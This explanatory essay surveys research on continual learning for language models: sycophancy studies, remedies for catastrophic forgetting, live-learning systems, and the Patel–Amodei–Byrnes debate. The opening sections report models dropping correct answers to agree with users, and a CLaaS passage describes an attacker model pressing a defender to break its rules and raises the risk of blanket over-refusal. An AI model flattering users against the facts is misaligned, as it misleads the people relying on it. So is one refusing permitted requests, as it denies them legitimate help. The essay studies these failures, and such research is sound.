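Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Without special instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on questions with two options, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the model ended up right 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% when it was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. The instruction made little difference to its accuracy on ordinary questions, so the model often abandoned a right answer because the user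 argued against it.

People liked the more accurate version less. In a study of 200 people who discussed topics such as a four-day week, it scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version. Versions with instructions to flatter did no better than the default, perhaps because the default was already agreeable. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement. In a separate study, 198 people used the different versions to improve emails, and the final emails were about equally good.

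Memory may also make models flatter users more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversations that revealed something about a person also raised it, even if they came from a different user. This is stronger evidence for an effect of memory than OpenAI had in 2025.

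Better ratings might not remove sycophancy, because some of it develops before models train on ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through training. After the models learned to imitate example responses, but before they trained on preferences between responses, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

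*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that models fresh from pretraining already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it, but every model gave in to such objections more often after later training.

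The models in both studies are small. Many of the example responses that Yang and colleagues' models imitated came from larger models trained on human preferences, so people's ratings may have influenced the smaller models indirectly. Even so, the results fit OpenAI's explanation of the April update, which is that the main reward signal had been suppressing a tendency the model already had.

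## Changing the weights after release without losing old skills

OpenAI could undo the April update because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o. Constant rollbacks would defeat the purpose of a model that keeps learning after release, so its updates must preserve existing skills. Training on something new often damages seemingly unrelated skills. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that large language models are just as prone to it.

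### How one training step can undo another

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does at a task. A training step lowers it by moving the weights against its gradient, which has one number per weight. Write *g* for the gradient of an old task, *h* for the gradient of a new one and η for the step size. A step on the new task changes the weights by −η*h*, and the loss on the old task then changes by about

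−η × (*g* · *h*),

where *g* · *h* is the dot product, found by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the old task's loss is *g* = (1, 0), the gradient of the new task's loss is *h* = (−0.5, 1), and the step size is η = 0.1. The dot product is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, so a gradient step on the new task changes the old loss by about −0.1 × (−0.5) = +0.05. It changes the new loss by about −0.1 × (0.25 + 1) = −0.125. The model gets worse at the old task because the step increases the first weight, which lowers the new loss but raises the old one. If *h* had been (0.5, 1), a step with the same η would have improved both tasks.

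This estimate holds only for small steps. After thorough training on the old task, the gradient of that task's loss is close to zero, so the first step on a new task does almost no harm to the old skill. But each step moves the weights further from values that work well for the old task, and later steps can do more damage.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, apply the same formula to language models and describe two kinds of forgetting. In a collision, one or a few training examples strongly contradict something the model is confident about. In erosion, many weak conflicts add up until the model's behaviour shifts. They detect likely collisions by giving each training token a score:

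energy = 1 − 2*p* + the sum of the squares of all the token probabilities,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token in the training text. Suppose the tenant's chatbot is 99% sure of "thirty" and gives "sixty" 1%, and the text says "sixty". The energy is 1 − 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.96, just under the maximum of 2. If the chatbot had been evenly split, it would be 0.5.

Leaving out tokens with extreme scores reduces collisions, but it would also leave out this correction, and confident mistakes are the most important ones to fix with feedback.

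### Replay and adapters

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old training material into the new. In the two-weight example, adding the old gradient to the new one gives (0.5, 1). A step based on this sum lowers the old loss by 0.05, but it lowers the new loss by only 0.075, compared with 0.125 using the new gradient alone.

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a model kept a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge when replayed old material made up only 10% of the training data. The model can also generate the replay examples itself, which could help people who want to update a model but don't have its original training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a toy model with 2 million weights that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and another kind of addition in turn. Replaying examples that the model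 had generated eliminated the forgetting.

Replay sometimes helps with the new task too. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), mixing in general text helped as much as having 1.87 times as many instruction-following examples, but only as much as having 1.09 times as many code examples. The best mix changes during training, because a model forgets some things faster than others. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), Thede, Chen and colleagues measure what the model is forgetting and replay more of it. Their method matched or beat carefully tuned fixed mixes.

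Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that replay won't scale well, because the more a model has learned, the more old data it has to be retrained on. Modern models also go through several stages of training, each of which adds skills worth keeping.

Another approach freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter. The most common version is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which replaces a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. According to Transformer, Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way.

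The original weights stay intact, but the model can still lose old skills while the adapter is attached, because the adapter changes its outputs. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that models trained with the usual small adapters learned programming and mathematics substantially less well than with full training, but kept more of their other abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reduces forgetting further by penalising the changes that matter most to old skills. The most cautious version of this method scored 65.9% on earlier material, compared with 60.9% for ordinary LoRA.

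### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues instead tried to change only the weights needed for a new fact. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one layer with a memory of a million slots. Each token uses only a tiny fraction of the slots, but some slots help with grammar or other general tasks, so changing every slot in use still causes forgetting.

They therefore ranked slots with a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

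score = (the slot's share of all lookups in this batch) × log[(B + 1) / (*b* + 1)],

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and *b* is the number of those batches in which the slot came up.

Suppose a batch about a new fact involves 10,000 lookups. Slot 1 receives 50 of them but also appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches, so its score is 0.005 × log(1,001/1,001) = 0. Slot 2 receives only 20 but appears in just nine ordinary batches, so its score is 0.002 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.009. Training updates slot 2 but not slot 1. Updating the 500 highest-scoring slots, or 0.05% of the memory, was enough for the model to learn single facts.

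The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% of its starting value with full training, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. The model learned at least as many of the new facts with sparse updates as with the other two methods.

None of the three methods used replay, which might have narrowed the gap. The model also had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, unlike most existing models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already pretrained models and also reports minimal forgetting.

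### Training on the model's own answers

A fourth remedy is to train the model on its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning, which does this, with supervised fine-tuning, which uses answers from elsewhere. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. When both methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old skills.

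They explain this with a small experiment in which a network sees a handwritten digit and should answer with any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Suppose it sees a 4 and answers "4" 60% of the time, "6" 20% and "7" 20%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so the network might end up answering "4" 75% of the time and "6" 25%. A supervised dataset might happen to label every picture of a 4 as "6", which would train the network to answer "6" every time. Both networks would always be right, but the second would have changed much more.

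KL divergence measures the size of such a change. If the new model gives answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*) and the old one gave it *q*(*y*), then

KL = the sum of *p*(*y*) × log[*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)] over all answers.

This comes to log(0.75/0.6), or 0.22, for the first network and log(1/0.2), or 1.61, for the second. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. Supervised training on labels chosen to keep KL as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which supervised training can also do.

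*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that models forget less when they train on their own answers, but the correlation it reported between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. That would explain about 27% of the variation, so KL is a useful warning sign but not a reliable predictor of how much a model will forget.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but often people have only an example of a good answer. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use such examples to train a model on its own answers. One copy of the model, the student, is given only the question and writes a response. Another copy, the teacher, is also given the example, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. The method for learning from follow-up messages by users of ChatGPT-style chatbots works in much the same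 way, except that the teacher is given the user's complaint instead of an example.

Putting the right example in the context of a 7-billion-weight model raised its success at choosing software tools from 42% to 100%. The model with the example in context, which serves as the teacher, stayed closer to the original model (a KL divergence of 0.68) than a model trained to imitate the examples did (1.26). In another test, a model learned three skills in turn and kept each one, while a model trained by ordinary imitation lost each skill as it began learning the next. But someone still has to supply a good answer, as with the corrections at the simulated bank.

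### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Researchers usually test these methods on different problems, which makes them hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), published in July, puts eight methods through the same procedure. A model goes through a fixed series of stages, and each method may update it between stages within the same computing budget. After every stage, the researchers test it on all the stages, including those still to come. This gives two measures:

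- backward transfer = the average, over earlier stages, of the final score minus the score straight after training on that stage;
- forward transfer = the average, over later stages, of the score just before training on that stage minus the original model's score.

Suppose a model's score on task A falls from 70 right after training on it to 50 at the end of all training, and its score on task B falls from 65 to 63. Backward transfer is the average change, (−20 − 2) / 2 = −11, so the model has forgotten a good deal. Suppose also that the model scored 44 on B before training on it, compared with 40 for the original model, and 37 on task C before training on it, compared with 35. Forward transfer is the average gain over the original model, (4 + 2) / 2 = +3.

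Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, without its step-by-step reasoning mode.

| Family | Method | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | GEPA | Rewrites the instructions and keeps versions that score well |
| Prompts | ACE | Edits a playbook of lessons |
| Supervised | SFT | Imitates the right answers |
| Supervised | SDFT | Learns new answers while staying close to its previous self |
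| Reinforcement | GRPO | Writes eight answers and favours the better ones |
| Reinforcement | SDPO | Learns from pairs of its own better and worse answers |
| Compression | Cartridges | Condenses material into a block of numbers that the frozen model reads |
| Compression | In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights while reading an input, then resets them |

This version of SDFT uses the model from the previous stage as its teacher, whereas the original uses a copy of the model that is given an example.

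No method won everywhere:

| What changed | Best methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The type of task | SDFT | Finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks |
| Individual facts | GRPO and SDPO | About 0.22 in the last stage of a cleaned-up test, compared with 0.17 before training |
| A slow, noisy trend | SDFT and Cartridges | Up to 62% on future years for SDFT, and 55% to 58% for Cartridges |
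| Conditions created by the agent's own actions | ACE and SFT, the only two tested | Success on three-step tasks rose from 32.4% to 46.5% with ACE, and from 0% to 40.0% with SFT |

**New types of task.** The model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then biology questions, with 500 training examples each. GEPA, which tunes the instructions and keeps the weights frozen, improved by almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, apparently because instructions tuned for one task didn't suit the next. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't prevent forgetting. Only SDFT finished without getting worse at any task.

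Some of this forgetting may be superficial. Each task required its own answer format, and a right answer in the wrong format scored zero. A model that put its finance answers in the biology format would seem to have forgotten finance. The test sets were also small. With 50 tool-use questions, a score of 58% has a standard error of about 7 points.

**Changed facts.** The researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They trained the model on facts that had changed and checked whether it still knew facts that hadn't. In the first version, GEPA learned the most new facts, scoring 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on them fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, which looked like serious damage.

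Much of that damage disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many Wikipedia edits had only changed the formatting or reordered a list, so there was no new fact to learn. After the researchers used another model to filter these out and gave near-misses partial credit, SDFT's score on unchanged facts stayed flat. But SFT and SDFT learned almost none of the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO did somewhat better, with a small gain of about 0.05.

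The experiment's design may partly explain the low scores. Each stage had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. If the two sets didn't overlap, the model had no direct way to learn the answers, because knowing one town's new mayor doesn't help it name another's. The comparison also left out the obvious alternative of looking up the facts.

In the slow-trend test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The right answer was what the price actually did after the report came out. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while GRPO, GEPA and ACE did badly. A share can rise after a bad report for unrelated reasons, and a method that reacts strongly to each result will learn from such coincidences.

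The 62% comes from the last stage that could be tested on a future year. Only 2020 remained, with 50 test reports, so the 95% margin is about 13 points either way, which doesn't rule out guessing.

In the last test, agents carried out chains of linked tasks in an imitation of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A program checked whether each step had worked. ACE helped a model with 32 billion weights, but it apparently wrote its playbook from the same set of about 30 chains that it was tested on. The 8-billion-weight model learned by imitating larger models' attempts that the program had judged successful, so the outcomes that shaped its weights came from other models' actions. Even after training, it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains, or about two in 30.

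The paper concludes that different kinds of change require different kinds of update, and cautions against treating its results as a final ranking. That caution seems right, because each weight-training stage had only about 16 steps, and a different budget or a larger model could change the order. The paper also finds prompt-based methods insufficient in most settings, but it didn't test a plain record of past attempts, which did better than ACE in one of the benchmarks of frozen agents.

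### Recalling a fact and using it

A model may repeat a new fact but fail to use it when it is relevant. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that has memorised the fact that the clothing chain H&M left Russia but still recommends shopping at H&M in Moscow. The paper tests for this with invented news about 1,000 people, companies and other subjects, so that no model can have already been trained on it.

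*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a broader test, ImprintBench, which covers news, changes to programming tools and users' changing personal histories. It tests six abilities. Suppose a city raises the notice that tenants must give from thirty days to sixty. Questions like these would test each one:

| Ability | Question or test |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | How much notice does the city require? |
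| Updating | Does the model stop giving the old answer? |
| Indirect reference | What does the rule that the council passed in March require? |
| Combining facts | If I give notice on June 1, when can I leave? |
| Implicit relevance | Can you help me plan a move at the end of this month? |
| Knowing its limits | Does the rule apply to lodgers, if the announcement doesn't mention them? |

Training on the sentence "tenants must give sixty days' notice" might be enough for a model to answer the first question. The fifth doesn't mention notice, but a tenant who asks it could lose a month's rent if the model doesn't bring up the sixty-day rule. ImprintBench found common, systematic failures both in methods that train the weights and in methods that look up information. Passing a simple recall test is therefore weak evidence that an update will improve a model's advice.

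### Learning to predict text

Some designs let a model change some of its weights while it reads. Google's Titans, according to Transformer, attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model. When the text contains something surprising, the module changes its weights to predict it better. Nested Learning, a later Google design, has fast layers that change immediately and slow layers that preserve older knowledge.

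These designs learn from the text, so they learn about consequences only if the text reports them. If such a model reads the tenant's original chat, which ends with the wrong advice and a thank-you, its weights change to make that conversation less surprising. The change would be the same if the lease had required thirty days and the advice had been right. If the tenant later writes "I lost a month's rent because the lease said sixty days", the module can learn from that too. But predicting a complaint is different from giving better advice, so the design still needs a way to use the complaint to improve the advice.

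Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made models forget a little less. Google's tests of HOPE, a model built this way, didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

### Turning experience into lessons, and lessons into weights

A method called Online Experiential Learning learns from actions and the replies they get. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, designed it at Microsoft for a company that can collect records of what its model did but can't rerun the users' situations. It needs no numerical reward and works in rounds:

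1. The released model acts, and the software records each action and the text that comes back.
2. The model reads the records one at a time and adds general lessons to a list.
3. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, gets the lessons in its context. The model being trained doesn't.
4. The model responds to situations from a second set of records, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.
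5. The company releases the updated model, which collects new records.

The last steps are a form of self-distillation that uses lessons from experience instead of an expert's example. The method covers the four steps from a consequence to a better answer: the returned text is the observation, the records preserve it, the lessons link results to the actions that caused them, and training changes the weights.

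The researchers tested it on two small puzzle games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban, the player must push a box onto a target. After each move, the game reports what happened, for instance that the player hit a wall.

| | Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | Sokoban, 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.3% | 7.5% |
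| Lessons in context | 23.8% | 18.2% |
| Lessons trained into the weights | 31.1% | 21.4% |

These are success rates after one round, and further rounds raised them. By the third round in Frozen Lake, responses were also about 30% shorter. The model still followed ordinary instructions almost as well as it did originally, whereas training on answers written by the teacher clearly reduced this ability.

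Writing lessons first mattered. In Sokoban, raw records raised success to only 10.9% in context and 7.8% after training. In the text games, by contrast, raw histories did best on average, perhaps because these much smaller models are worse at finding what matters in a long record. Lessons from a larger model also helped less than the smaller model's own, bringing it to 22.7% in Frozen Lake instead of 31.1%.

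Frozen Lake is a very easy test of generalisation, though. The grid is three by three. If the start and goal are in opposite corners, as in the standard game, two holes can be placed in the other seven squares in only 21 ways. The 128 test maps must then include many repeats, and training probably covered most of the same layouts. The Sokoban result is better evidence, since a six-by-six grid allows far more layouts.

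The games also show every result accurately and immediately. If a user's last message thanks the model for bad advice, the model could just as easily write a lesson to give that advice again. Dong and colleagues don't select the best lessons, because a deployed system would have no score to select them by. A false lesson in a memory file is visible and easy to delete, but once it is in the weights, a company may have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version to remove it.

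### Learning during live use

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that learns while running. Users reach it through an ordinary chat connection, and it saves each conversation with a score. A second process trains a LoRA adapter on recent conversations and loads the new version into the running model. Each situation occurs only once, as it would with real customers, so the system can't try several answers to the same request and compare them.

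The defender, again Qwen3-8B, had to follow complicated rules while another model, the attacker, tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker adapted as the defender improved. The test had 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and a program checked whether the defender followed its rules. The table shows average success rates over nine runs, with forgetting measured in percentage points.

| Method | Unseen later scenarios | Forgetting | All scenarios at the end |
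|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

The methods in the last three rows use reinforcement learning to change the adapter. REINFORCE++ and PPO learn from the scores alone, while SDPO, in the form used here, also turns feedback into text and learns from it by self-distillation. As at the simulated bank, the system learned more from an explanation than from a verdict. The 61.2% figure better indicates how well the system would handle new attacks, because the final figure includes scenarios it had trained on.

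The system replays recent conversations because it has so few, not to protect what the model learned in pretraining. With REINFORCE++, keeping each conversation for more updates improved results up to 25, but training became unstable at 50 because the old conversations no longer reflected how the current model behaved. Cursor's live training avoided this by collecting new data for each version, but few companies have enough users to do that.

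The forgetting column covers only earlier attack scenarios, so it wouldn't show whether a defender had learned to resist attacks by refusing more requests in general. The poor result for examples in context may also be due more to the 8-billion-parameter model's size than to the approach, since much larger frozen models gained a lot from their records in the text games.

### From eight billion weights to a trillion

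Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. HOPE has at most 1.3 billion weights, and Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion. Transformer cites an estimate of a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model when it came out in late 2025.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues write that they do, Fallah and colleagues write that they forget more, and both groups cite work by Luo and colleagues in support. Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests that a company can keep updating all the weights of a commercial model, but only with tests and human supervision.

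Tests of continual learning are also short. The longest series in the July comparison had six stages, and a model that learned every day would exceed that number within a week. Ren and colleagues found that long training can gradually make a model worse at learning anything new, because the layer that turns its internal state into words passes back weaker training signals. Restoring that layer recovered only part of the lost ability.

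## The dispute over whether deployed models need to keep learning

Researchers still use small models to test most methods for changing weights after release, and people who follow AI closely disagree about how much a method that worked well would matter. Some think AI can't take over whole jobs until it learns from its work as an employee does. Others expect long contexts and good notes to be enough, even with frozen weights. Even if weight changes worked well, companies would have to decide whether to allow them while people are using the model.

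### Patel's saxophone students

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case for learning on the job in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had probably spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays, and he rated the models "5/10" at these tasks. His main complaint was that they didn't get better. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs, then improved as it picked up his style from his rewrites. It lost what it had learned when the session ended. But his human editors had become very good by noticing many small things about his taste and his audience.

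Patel compares this to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. In Patel's version, the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no set of notes could make this work. In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he retold the story with students who write the notes themselves, as AI agents now do. He argues that even an endless line of them would fail, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

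The comparison works best for skills that the model lacks and that are hard to put into words. But a trained model is often more like an experienced player joining a new band, who would benefit a lot from being told in writing that the singer slows down before the chorus. How well the comparison fits a job therefore depends on how much the job requires new skills rather than new information.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives an example of a new skill from a biologist's work. She told him at a dinner that her job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that the training would cover only one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and the next small task would need its own training. If the training costs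 £5,000 to set up and saves one laboratory £600 a year, it isn't worth doing, but it would pay for itself in a month if 100 laboratories could share it. Patel accepts that developers should train models once on common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one workplace.

The price of such training could also fall. In a comment on Patel's first essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix the model's poor performance on the podcast tasks, and that an AI could run the training itself. If that cut the set-up cost from £5,000 to £50, even the single laboratory would gain more than it spent.

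### Amodei and Lambert on longer contexts

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive when an AI would be as good as a video editor who had worked for Patel for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds. He also doubted that learning on the job, in Patel's sense, was necessary for most of AI's economic value.

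Amodei thought two abilities that models already have "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he wasn't sure. The first is that training on a very wide range of material gives models skills that generalise to new tasks. The second is that they adapt within their context, which he described as similar to human learning on the job but a little weaker and shorter-term. A context of a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He also said that Anthropic was working on models that learn on the job and had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two.

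Amodei's main example was programming, where a new employee may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read it into its context. Patel replied that programmers are unusual because their code is a written record of their work. Amodei answered that the context still supplied everything a person would have had to learn on the job. They largely agree about programming but disagree about how many other jobs leave such a complete record.

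For the video editor, Amodei imagined an AI that watches earlier interviews, reads what viewers write about them, studies past edits and asks the staff questions. Much of this collects feedback. That feedback would help the AI learn preferences that people can state or that show up in the edits, but it might help less with a sense of timing that nobody has put into words.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also replied to Patel in 2025. He called continual learning, as Patel describes it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He argued that models were already good at picking up context, but nobody was giving them enough of it. Everything he had published in the newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens, by one model's estimate. That would have fitted into an existing model's context, but he had never tried it. He expected better management of such material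 in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. He also doesn't think models have to learn as people do, and compares them to aircraft, which engineers no longer try to model on birds.

A model could learn how Lambert writes from an archive of his finished posts, but not which drafts he rejected or why. He suggests adding figures on how each post performed, which would supply some information about outcomes. Better context management can give the model such information only if someone has recorded it.

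Forecasts vary widely. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. One of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario replied with even odds by the end of 2028, expecting AI to speed up AI research. According to Transformer, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel that the problem was important, while the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Leading models were still frozen in late 2026. Patel's December 2025 forecast has held up better so far. He expected early, partial versions first, with human-level learning taking another five to ten years.

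### Fifty days of notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay by HunterJay, makes the most detailed case for notes. In its scheme, a frozen model finishes each task by writing a few short memories, such as "this company prefers German", which stay in its context from then on. It also writes longer documentation, which it stores on disk and looks up when needed.

HunterJay works out how long this could last, using invented figures. Suppose the context holds a million tokens, a task needs 500,000 of them, and the model does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of memories from each. Then

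days until the memories fill the space = (1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50.

If the model keeps only 100 tokens per task, the space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. The simulated bank somewhat supports this step, because each model there benefited from notes the other had written.

But the calculation shows only that the notes would fit, not that they would contain what matters. Suppose an employee reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day. Over six months, or about 130 working days, that comes to 6.5 million words, or nearly nine million tokens. The full record is about nine times as long as a one-million-token context, so the model has to leave most of it out. Patel reported that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary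 left out the reason for it.

HunterJay's explanation is that good notes are hard to write, because the model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself won't know and how that copy will interpret a short message. The essay proposes training this ability directly with reinforcement learning. One copy does a task and writes notes, and a new copy uses them on other tasks. The reward depends on how well both copies do, with a small penalty for length. Most of the later tasks would be similar to the first, but about a tenth would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes.

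One reader objected in the comments that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but can't become as good as the best human players that way. HunterJay replied that Claude can play a newly invented game after reading the rules and some examples, and that notes about its mistakes would help the next copy play better. Both claims could be true, since notes may help a beginner become decent but not a master. Another reader compared heavy reliance on notes to being a goldfish. HunterJay answered that people may need long-term memory only because they can keep about ten things in mind at once, whereas a model can work with a million tokens.

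### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a more fundamental reason for doubt in March 2026. In pretraining, models learn to predict what people write, including people who are learning something. One might hope that a model that predicts learners well enough would also learn as they do. Byrnes argues that it wouldn't:

1. A learning algorithm, such as a program that masters an Atari game by trial and error, keeps changing its weights. Over millions of steps, later changes build on earlier ones.
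2. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind language models, watches this program improve and learns to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the transformer.
3. To keep improving as the program would over the next ten million moves, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of all those weight changes using only the temporary numbers it computes from its context.
4. No transformer of practical size can do this. The only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, which means changing real weights.

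On this view, a frozen model can imitate Joe both before he studies category theory, a branch of mathematics, and after a month of study. But it can't imitate his learning during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years of work in a field missing from its training data.

The dispute is over the fourth step. Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could imitate the program, so the question is what real networks can do. He also accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, and the frozen models in the text games did improve when they had a record. One of his readers trained a small network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing between slot machines over 50 rounds, and the network kept learning up to round 100. But that strategy requires storing only a count and an average for each machine, far less than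 a program learning to play Atari games has to store.

Byrnes proposes a harder test, in which researchers would train a model only on text from before linear algebra existed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it to extend the subject. He predicts that the model would fail, because each concept depends on others that it doesn't understand either. He notes that nobody has run this experiment.

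Critics reply that a model can work through the textbook slowly by writing notes to itself. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, say 100, so it can take only about 100 sequential steps before it writes the next token. If it writes 10,000 tokens, it can take about a million steps. But the early layers can use conclusions from the later layers only after the model has written them down. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens carry at most about 21 kilobytes.

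Notes are tiny compared with the billions of weights that training can change. They still work well in familiar fields because they can draw on concepts already in those weights. Their small size matters most when almost everything is new, as in Byrnes's test.

Reinforcement learning weakens the part of the argument that concerns imitation. Developers can reward any way of taking notes that leads to success, including ways no person has used, so the model isn't restricted to copying learners. But, as another reader pointed out, the limit on sequential steps is the same however developers set the weights. The argument is therefore about frozen networks, and reinforcement learning would avoid it completely only if it kept changing the weights after release.

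Byrnes also has a much longer period in mind than Patel does. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes him on the kind of learning that took humanity from 30,000 BC to the present, with new fields building on earlier ones. He calls this "simply impossible in LLMs", and adds that if he is wrong, it would at least require changing the weights. He could be right about this while Amodei is right about most office jobs, because those jobs rarely require inventing a new field.

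### Jobs with and without a checker

In his comment on Patel's essay, Greenblatt also describes how people learn on the job. They notice that something went well or badly, because a colleague tells them or they can see the result, and they adjust after only a few examples. He thinks AI models judge their own results less reliably and need more examples, but that these are differences of degree.

An editor who works on 50 interviews in six months and gets ten comments on each receives 500 pieces of feedback, which can be plenty for a person to learn from. The July comparison of eight learning methods also used 500 training examples per stage, and its results were mixed. A method that learned as much from 500 comments as a person does would be a big step forward for jobs like this, but it would still need to receive the comments.

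Mathematics is close to the opposite extreme. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude's weights presumably stayed fixed during the work, as they do in the models Anthropic releases.

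At ten tokens a line, the proof would be 170 million tokens long, or 170 full contexts, so Claude can't have had all of it in context at once. Lean makes this possible because once it has accepted an intermediate result, later steps can use the result's short statement without rereading its proof. This case shows that stored text can support a very long piece of original work.

The checker also stops errors from accumulating. If each of 1,000 steps had a 1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, the whole chain would be correct only about 0.004% of the time. A checker flags each error so that the model can try again. An editor's note that "the host dislikes slow openings" has no such check, so it might be wrong, or true only of some interviews.

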